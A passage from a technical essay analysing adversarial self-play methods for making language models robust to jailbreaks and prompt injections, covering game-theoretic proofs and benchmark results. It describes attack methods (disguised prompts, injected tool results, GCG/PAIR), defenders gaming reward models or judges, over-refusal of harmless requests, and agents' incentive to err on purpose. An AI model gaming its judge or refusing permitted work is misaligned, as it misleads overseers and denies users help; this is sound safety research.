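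*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection and uses a stricter notion, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The defender can always refuse at a loss of 0, so at this equilibrium no answer it might draw has a loss above 0. The proof is short because the definition already contains most of the conclusion. A developer still has to find a way to train the model on prompts the attacker doesn't send.

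In both theorems, "safe" means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe. If the reward model overlooks some kind of harm, the defender loses no reward by causing it and a strictly opposed attacker gains none by drawing it out, so neither is rewarded for exposing the mistake. A defender may also learn to fool the reward model. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), switching language was an easy way to do this, so the defender gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin.

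Liu and colleagues tested for this problem by training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and measuring results with WildGuard. The model did better on 8 of 11 measures than one trained with WildGuard. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from exploiting one judge's quirks, although both judges could miss the same harms.

### Does the theorem cover the game that Liu and colleagues train?

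In the implemented game, a refusal has a loss of $-h-f$ on a harmful prompt and $f-h$ on a harmless one, rather than 0. A defender can therefore guarantee a loss of at most $f-h$ by refusing everything, and the same proof rules out harmful answers only if $h$ is larger than $f$.

A defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can do better than one that refuses everything, by refusing only the harmful prompts and answering the rest. Its loss is then $-h-f$ on every prompt, the lowest in the table. At any equilibrium of this part of the game, the defender must have this loss on every prompt, because otherwise the attacker would send a prompt where the loss is higher. This rules out both refusing everything and occasionally giving harmful answers. So if the judge's labels are right and the model is capable of this behaviour, the implemented rewards support a stronger guarantee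 than the published theorem.

The terms for format and faithfulness are harder to fit into a zero-sum game. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as limits on the strategies each player may use. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They argue that the game within these limits is zero-sum and that the theorem applies unchanged.

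The proof needs changes, though. A defender that refuses everything is no longer allowed, so the second inequality must use a different defender for comparison, such as one that refuses only harmful prompts. The first inequality assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, but a faithful attacker can only rewrite the seed it receives. The guarantee therefore covers only faithful rewrites of the seeds, a much smaller set than all prompts.

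Training enforces these limits only through penalties. Liu and colleagues note that the game approaches the strictly limited one as the penalties grow, and that large finite penalties approximate it. With a finite penalty, the attacker is already only partly opposed to the defender. If it finds a prompt that draws a harmful answer but departs from the seed, it will use that prompt only when the gain exceeds the penalty.

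### Why the proof fails for a partly opposed attacker

Suppose a fraudster can send two prompts, one asking for a scam email and the other asking how much of a medicine is safe to take. The defender loses 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to either prompt and 0 if it refuses. The fraudster gains 1 from a scam email but nothing from a dangerous dose.

Suppose the fraudster always asks for the email, and the defender refuses it but would answer the medicine question with a dangerous dose. The fraudster can't gain by switching, because neither prompt produces anything it wants. The defender can't gain either, because it already gives the best answer to the only prompt it receives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though one of the defender's two answers is harmful. A strictly opposed attacker would switch to the medicine question and raise the loss from 0 to 1.

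The first inequality in the proof fails. The attacker's best response now implies $G(\hat p,x)\le G(\hat p,\hat q)$, where $G$ is the attacker's utility, which places no limit on $L(\hat p,x)$. The second inequality still holds, so the average loss over the prompts the attacker sends is at most 0. If the defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately, the defender also gives a best answer to every prompt the attacker sends with positive probability. The guarantee then disappears only for prompts the attacker never sends, but someone else may send those. For example, a patient who asks about the medicine will get the dangerous answer.

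The theorem of Wen and colleagues still holds, because its proof doesn't use the attacker's aims. But training on this fraudster's prompts would never expose the defender to the medicine question. The model might learn to answer it safely by generalising from other prompts, but the game doesn't ensure this. Strict opposition is useful in training because it gives the attacker a reason to look for any prompt that the defender answers badly.

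### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of that Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. They tested them on 14 benchmarks, made up of 11 fixed safety tests and three attack methods that adapt to the model under attack.

The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, on four collections of disguised harmful requests. Each cell lists the rates for the original model, a model trained only as a defender on a fixed set of prompts, and Self-RedTeam, in that order. Training for the last two also used their own original answers.

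| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 36.5 / 30.0 / 24.5 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 30.3 / 20.2 / 17.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 16.9 / 12.2 / 8.0 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 23.7 / 10.2 / 9.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 |
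| Llama 8B, refusals removed | 99.1 / 43.2 / 24.0 | 47.8 / 25.1 / 13.8 | 65.4 / 26.0 / 22.1 | 93.7 / 45.2 / 39.6 |

Self-RedTeam made every model much safer than it was originally. The advertised reduction of up to 95% matches the result on plain harmful requests, where Llama's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests, the four ordinary models' failure rates fell by between about a third and two thirds.

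The advantage over training on fixed prompts is less consistent. Self-RedTeam did better for all five models on WildJailbreak, which is also the source of the seed prompts, and on WildGuardTest, but on DAN it did better only for the model with refusals removed. The fixed prompts were plain requests, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of an adaptive attacker from the benefit of seeing any disguised requests. Self-RedTeam also trained on 50% more examples.

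The results also show that training stopped far from the theorem's equilibrium, where all these rates would be zero. Late in training, almost 100% of the defender's answers to its own attacker were harmless, but it still gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak requests. The trained attacker was evidently missing many prompts that work.

One reason may be that the attacker shares its parameters with a model trained to be safe. The Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less of the requests to write an attack, but the Llama attacker refused 25%, and an attacker that refuses is not playing a best response.

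The comparison using adaptive attacks covered only the three Qwen models, and the results were mixed. PAIR, which revises its prompts after each answer, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14B model, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which works over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 80% of requests against the 7B model, down from 88%, a difference of four requests out of 50.

### Attack diversity

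An attacker that keeps finding new kinds of attack gives the defender more to learn from. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by similarity in meaning. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's most common tactic made up 30% of its attacks.

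Much of this difference seems to come from the other attacker getting worse. In a separate comparison with an untrained Llama attacker, Self-RedTeam increased diversity by only about 4%.

Letting the defender adapt may not be enough to keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternately trained separate attackers and defenders with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs for the same request. The attackers' diversity tended to collapse even though the defender kept changing, and two recent remedies didn't prevent it. An attacker responding to the current defender needs only the single most effective prompt, so game theory gives no reason to expect variety.

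### Refusals and general ability

A safer model can be less useful. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the models answered fell from 99% to about 97% for the Qwen models, from 98% to 94% for Llama, and from 99% to 81% for the Llama model with refusals removed.

Training the model on its own original answers as well as the game preserved its conversational ability but made it somewhat less safe. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4o, the original Qwen 14B won 36.9% of comparisons. It won 21.0% after the game alone and 38.1% with the extra training. The extra training also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

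Liu and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal. This is true of knowledge, since scores on the broad exam MMLU hardly changed. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scores for the four ordinary models fell by about 6 to 8.5 percentage points.

Private reasoning helped some models much more than others. Without private reasoning and the extra practice, Llama answered only 53% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Without them, Qwen 14B had lower attack success rates than with the full method on all four tests in the table, and almost the same score on AlpacaEval 2.

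### Other red-teaming games

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) had already treated red-teaming as a zero-sum game, played over several rounds of conversation, in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. Their method keeps a population of strategies for each side, looks for the best mixture, and is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Mixing strategies resembles the averaging that can stop two players from cycling.

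In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained two separate models and gave the attacker a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. They prove that after $T$ rounds, an idealised version of the training is within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ of an equilibrium, so cutting that distance to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that each player solves its problem exactly in every round, which reinforcement learning on a large model only approximates.

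In the experiments, the diversity bonus reduced successful attacks more than the game did. On a set of red-teaming prompts from Anthropic, the attack success rate was 10.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 9.3% after the two-player game and 4.5% after the game with the bonus. The bonus depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the defender's best responses, but it gives the attacker a reason to prefer a new prompt to a more damaging one.

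Wen and colleagues also use separate models, because they think opposite objectives interfere when one model learns both. They first teach the attacker to disguise requests, then train the two models alternately. On WildJailbreak, they report an attack success rate of 70.1% for the original Qwen 7B, 44.2% for Self-RedTeam and 19.8% for their method, MAGIC. This comparison favours MAGIC, because Qwen3Guard was the judge in both its training and the test. With GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC still beat Self-RedTeam by 4 to 12 percentage points against five automated attacks.

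Another experiment tested what an adapting attacker adds. With the attacker frozen after its initial training, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the defender, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But this defender answered only 81% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusals, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In this experiment, the adapting attacker made the defender more useful without making it safer.

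The largest project of this kind has moved away from a strictly zero-sum game. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against many defenders at once and then used to train GPT-5.6. The attacker specialises in prompt injections, instructions planted in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page. It may alter only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and it receives no reward for invalid attacks.

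GPT-Red earns reward for achieving a specific goal, such as getting the defender to reveal simulated private data, while the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. A defender that resists but fails to finish the task loses reward that the attacker doesn't gain. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers and that GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's most robust model so far against prompt injections. They still describe robustness as "far from solved".

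## What changes when the attacking language model has its own aim?

OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for reaching a chosen goal, not for every failure of the defender. Paulus and colleagues had already argued for rewarding attackers this way in December 2025, when they introduced a training method called AdvGame (presented at ICML 2026). They object to the zero-sum game because its attacker can win just by getting the defender to produce gibberish.

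### An attacker that wants a particular mistake

In AdvGame, as in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful or benign seed prompt, and the defender answers the rewritten version. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. The attacker's aim is to make the defender comply on harmful seeds and deflect on benign ones.

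Suppose a judge gives each answer a compliance score $C$ and a deflection score $D$, both from 0 to 1. On a harmful seed, the defender's loss is $1-D$ and the attacker's utility is $C$. On a benign seed, the loss is $1-C$ and the utility is $D$. The scores below are illustrative, but under the judge's instructions a plain refusal does count as a mediocre deflection, worth 3 to 5 points out of 10. The last two columns each give the defender's loss, then the attacker's utility.

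| Answer | $C$ | $D$ | Harmful seed | Benign seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the user asked | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Safe, related information | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Plain refusal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When the defender either complies or deflects, the attacker's utility equals the defender's loss, so the players are still strictly opposed. The two quantities differ only for answers that score badly on both scales. AdvGame is therefore closer to a zero-sum game than its description as "non-zero-sum" suggests.

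The change also removes the attacker's reason to search for some kinds of failure. The attacker gains nothing from a prompt that produces gibberish, so it won't look for the prompts that someone trying to disrupt a service would use. It also gains nothing by drawing a harmful answer from a benign seed. If a patient asks how much of a medicine is safe and the defender names a dangerous dose, the answer counts as compliance, so the attacker has failed.

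The gibberish objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues reward the defender according to whether its answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If their judge treats gibberish as neither, the defender wins completely by answering a harmless prompt with gibberish. When the prompt is harmful, gibberish earns the attacker a higher reward than a refusal but a lower one than a harmful answer. So some other outcome always rewards the attacker more than gibberish, although the attacker may still end up eliciting gibberish if harmful answers are hard to get.

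### How AdvGame trains the two models

For each seed, training goes through these steps:

1. Have the attacker write two versions of the seed.
2. Have the defender write two answers to each version.
3. Ask the judge which of the two answers to each version is better for the defender.
4. Ask the judge which version is better for the attacker, using the better answer to each.
5. Update each model to make its winning outputs more likely relative to its losing ones.

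In step 4, the judge ignores the worse of the defender's two answers, so the attacker gains little from a prompt that works only by luck. Paulus and colleagues found that this step produced a slightly better defender. The judge also checks whether each version keeps the meaning of its seed, and a version that changes the meaning always loses to one that keeps it.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. If $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers to prompt $x$, the defender minimises

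$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the current defender, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the winner's probability grows by a larger factor than the loser's. The parameter $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the defender close to the original model. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of answers.

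Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, whereas AdvGame trains a separate model for each role. Paulus and colleagues argue that any model able to write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. They have the judge compare answers in pairs because language models score single answers inconsistently. In steps 1 and 2, the prompts and answers come from running averages of recent versions of the models, which makes training steadier.

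It is not quite clear how much averaging they did. Their formula puts a weight of $\gamma = 0.95$ on the newest parameters, which would make the average almost the same as the current model. But they also call 0.95 a decay rate, which usually means the weight on the old average.

### Does the game have a unique equilibrium?

Paulus and colleagues claim that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Both players pay a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from their original models. For a seed $s$ of category $c$ (harmful or benign), let $\ell(c,s,x,y)$ be the defender's loss when it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Its best strategy is then

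$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{-\ell(c,s,x,y)/\beta}$$

The attacker's strategy doesn't appear in this formula. The defender can find the best answer to each prompt separately, and the penalty ensures that it has only one best strategy. Once the defender's strategy is fixed, the attacker's problem has a unique solution for the same reason. If this were right, the game would be unusually easy, because one could solve the defender's problem and then the attacker's, and there would be no reason for the players to cycle.

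The formula uses $c$ and $s$, but the defender sees only $x$. According to the appendix, the trained defender has to infer the category from the prompt, and the equilibrium strategy depends on the seed. The proof therefore applies to a different game, in which the defender knows what the attacker started from.

For example, a question about opening a locked car without the key could come from a harmful seed about theft or a benign one about lost keys. Suppose the two seeds are equally common, and the attacker can turn either into the same ambiguous question. The defender loses 1 if it helps the thief or deflects the owner, and 0 otherwise.

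| Harmful seeds sent as this question | Benign seeds sent as this question | Loss from complying | Loss from deflecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The defender's best answer depends on the attacker's mix. A defender that knew the seed would lose nothing in any row.

Suppose that the defender always recognises a seed sent in plain form, and complies with the ambiguous question with probability $a$. The ambiguous question then succeeds with probability $a$ for a harmful seed and $1-a$ for a benign one. If $a$ is strictly between 0 and 1, both probabilities are positive, while the plain version never succeeds, so the attacker sends every seed as the ambiguous question. Complying and deflecting are then equally good for the defender. Without the penalties, every value of $a$ therefore belongs to an equilibrium, and the defender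 loses 1/2 in all of them.

The penalties single out one equilibrium here. Suppose the original defender complies with the ambiguous question 90% of the time, and the original attacker uses it for half of each kind of seed. Under the published formula with $\beta = 0.1$, the defender complies almost 100% of the time for benign seeds and 0.04% of the time for harmful ones. But a defender that can't see the seed must comply with the same probability for both, which is about 81% at the equilibrium.

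In other cases, several equilibria remain even with the penalties. Suppose there are two harmful seeds on different topics, and the attacker can send either of two vague prompts, A or B, for each. The defender does best by deflecting on the right topic. If the best deflection leaks a little information, the attacker also prefers that deflection to an answer on the wrong topic, which is useless to both. In one equilibrium, A stands for the first topic and B for the second, and in another, the meanings are swapped. A small enough penalty removes neither equilibrium.

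If the lists of prompts and answers are finite, standard results still guarantee at least one equilibrium, because each player's problem is well behaved when the other's strategy is fixed. But the proof doesn't establish that there is only one, or that training will find it. Even the published formula assigns some probability to every answer the original model might produce, including harmful ones. Its guarantee is therefore weaker than that of the Self-RedTeam theorem, which rules out harmful answers from a defender that always answers a prompt the same way.

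### Results on Qwen and Llama

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The ordinary Llama tends to refuse to write attacks, so the Llama attacker was a version without that tendency. GPT-4o judged whether answers to the test prompts were harmful. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the original model, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, in that order.

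| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 38.6 / 22.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 | 29.7 / 9.8 / 2.1 |

For Qwen, the improvement over Self-RedTeam is large on every test. For Llama, it is smaller on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and on DAN the AdvGame model does worse than Self-RedTeam and only slightly better than the original. Latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, reduced the DAN success rate to 0% on the slightly older Llama 3, so Llama's weakness on DAN can be avoided.

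These tests use fixed prompts. For a harder test, Paulus and colleagues ran attacks that adapt to the model, using requests from HarmBench. PAIR and TAP write prompts that people can read. GCG adds unreadable text and needs access to the model's parameters. The last column is for AdvGame's own attacker, which succeeded on a request if any of its ten attempts worked. Each cell again lists the original model, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame.

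| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2 | 48.8 / 40.3 / 10.0 | 61.6 / 23.4 / 25.3 | 55.6 / 40.9 / 11.3 |
| Llama 8B | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1 | 49.0 / 34.5 / 12.8 | 42.8 / 25.3 / 24.4 | 34.4 / 15.9 / 9.7 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, but about the same against GCG. This fits the training, since the penalty keeps the attacker's prompts close to ordinary language and so effectively excludes unreadable prompts like GCG's from the attack set. Paulus and colleagues suggest filtering those out separately. They also offer the attacker as a tool for testing other models.

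The next table shows how each method affected the models' usefulness. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, compares a model's answers with another model's. The last two columns give the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Model and method | MMLU | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
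|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 71.8 | 29.4 | 29.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 71.9 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 52.2 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 71.8 | 30.7 | 27.6 | 61.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama, original | 69.3 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 98.8 | 84.4 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 64.8 | 22.3 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 69.1 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 69.9 | 88.0 |

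AdvGame kept most of the models' general ability and raised their Arena-Hard scores. Its main drawback is that Llama's score fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which look like attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Llama improved on XSTest, where harmless requests contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. So it seems to have learned to refuse prompts based more on their style than on their vocabulary.

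Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough convincing benign prompts of this style. They suggest adding such prompts to the training data, but left them out to study the game by itself. If they are right, the defender became too cautious because the attacker was too weak at half of its job, fooling the defender into deflecting benign requests.

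The comparison on Llama may have used a weaker version of Self-RedTeam than the one Liu and colleagues recommend. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues tested the model that Liu and colleagues had released, but for Llama they trained their own copy with the published code. That copy answered 72.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, while Liu and colleagues reported about 94% for their Llama. Different judges could explain some of this gap. The copy's low AlpacaEval score also resembles what happened to Qwen 14B when Liu and colleagues omitted the extra training on the model's own answers.

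### How much does the attacker's aim contribute?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in much more than the attacker's reward. It also uses separate models, paired comparisons, averaged generators and a different learning method. Each AdvGame run could last 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while Self-RedTeam took two to four hours on four GPUs. Paulus and colleagues also tuned AdvGame's settings extensively and used some of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts for validation, which may have raised its WildJailbreak score.

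Paulus and colleagues don't report the obvious experiment, which would keep everything else in AdvGame the same and reward the attacker for whatever the defender loses. They say that this zero-sum version would fail to get near the equilibrium, but they don't measure how often its attacker would produce gibberish. Their other experiments on Qwen provide only indirect evidence. The table gives attack success rates.

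| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| The same, attacker not trained to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| The same, answers judged one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| The same, without averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It scores single answers and uses a similar kind of reinforcement learning, but it keeps the separate models and the attacker's new aim. It beat Self-RedTeam by only about 2 points on HarmBench, compared with 12 for full AdvGame, and by 19 points on WildJailbreak, compared with 33. Even these gains could come from the separate models, the larger judge or the longer training rather than the attacker's new aim. Wen and colleagues also beat Self-RedTeam after giving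 the attacker and defender separate models, so separating them may help by itself.

The GRPO version gave harmful answers to 8.4% of HarmBench's undisguised requests, compared with 3.8% for Self-RedTeam. On Llama, it was too cautious. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on all four tests of disguised requests, but the model answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

Without the averaging, the defender is less safe than Self-RedTeam's on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though the attacker's aim is the same. So the new aim doesn't produce good results on its own. Averaging doesn't always help, either. When Paulus and colleagues added it to the GRPO version, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 14.9% to 33.6%, slightly above the untrained model's.

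The most informative experiment about aims used an attacker trained only to format its output correctly, with no reward for either compliance or gibberish. The defender still reached 5.1% on HarmBench, almost the same as with full training, though the trained attacker made a clearer difference on WildJailbreak and DAN. Training the attacker therefore helps, but most of AdvGame's improvement over the original model doesn't depend on the attacker's aim.

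This doesn't refute the objection to zero-sum training, because the experiment doesn't test whether an attacker that learned to provoke gibberish is worse than one that learned nothing. But Self-RedTeam made Qwen safer on three of the four fixed tests, so a zero-sum reward doesn't always make training useless.

Paired judging seems to matter because it is harder to exploit. When the judge scored answers one at a time, both players earned higher rewards during training, but the finished defender was less safe and less useful. Using a smaller judge also raised the rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models were again exploiting the judge's mistakes. A better scoring model might solve the same problem, so they don't claim that paired judging is always better.

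### Training two models to cooperate

Another approach trains the defender with a partner instead of an opponent. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe WaltzRL, which they call a positive-sum game. A conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent checks it. If the feedback agent flags the draft as unsafe or as an unnecessary refusal, it suggests how to improve it, and the conversation agent revises it. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

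During training, a separate judge labels every answer. The conversation agent's loss is 0 for an answer that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 1 for any other. The feedback agent's main reward is the amount by which its advice reduces that loss. If $\ell_t$ is the loss of the answer in round $t$, the reward for feedback in that round is

$$\ell_t - \ell_{t+1}$$

The feedback agent receives a reward of 1 when its advice turns an unsafe answer into a good one, and $-1$ when its advice spoils a good answer. It is also rewarded for judging the answer correctly and for using the right format. Zhang and colleagues give the reward for improvement only when the agent judged the answer correctly. Without this condition, the agent concentrated on improving answers and became worse at recognising which ones needed help.

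WaltzRL reduced the rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and the rate of unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9%. Ordinary safety filters can't reduce both, because they replace any answer they flag with a refusal. Two untrained models following the same procedure also reduced both rates, but the feedback agent intervened too often. The 4.6% isn't directly comparable with AdvGame's results, because the original models' WildJailbreak scores differ widely between the two sets of experiments.

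The content of the feedback matters as well as the verdict. Zhang and colleagues replaced WaltzRL's written advice with a standard sentence, based on the correct labels, that always told the conversation agent correctly what was wrong. The agent did worse than it had with the written advice. Detailed explanations were especially useful for getting the agent to answer harmless requests that it had first refused.

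Agents that maximise a shared goal can have an incentive to make mistakes on purpose. Zhang and colleagues define the overall goal as the sum of both agents' rewards over all rounds. A bad first answer followed by a successful correction adds more to this sum than a good first answer, because the feedback agent is rewarded for the improvement. The actual training avoids this problem by updating each agent on its own reward. It often trains the conversation agent on its first answer alone, so that agent has no reason to start badly.

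After training, AdvGame's defender answers users alone, and its attacker becomes a tool for testing models. WaltzRL instead uses both its models, a conversation agent and a feedback agent, to answer users. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack then has to fool both. If the conversation agent failed on 40% of attacks and the feedback agent missed 10% of those failures, only 4% of attacks would succeed. But that calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't choose prompts to fool the feedback agent too. WaltzRL draws its training prompts from a fixed collection, so no opponent searches for prompts on which both models fail during training.
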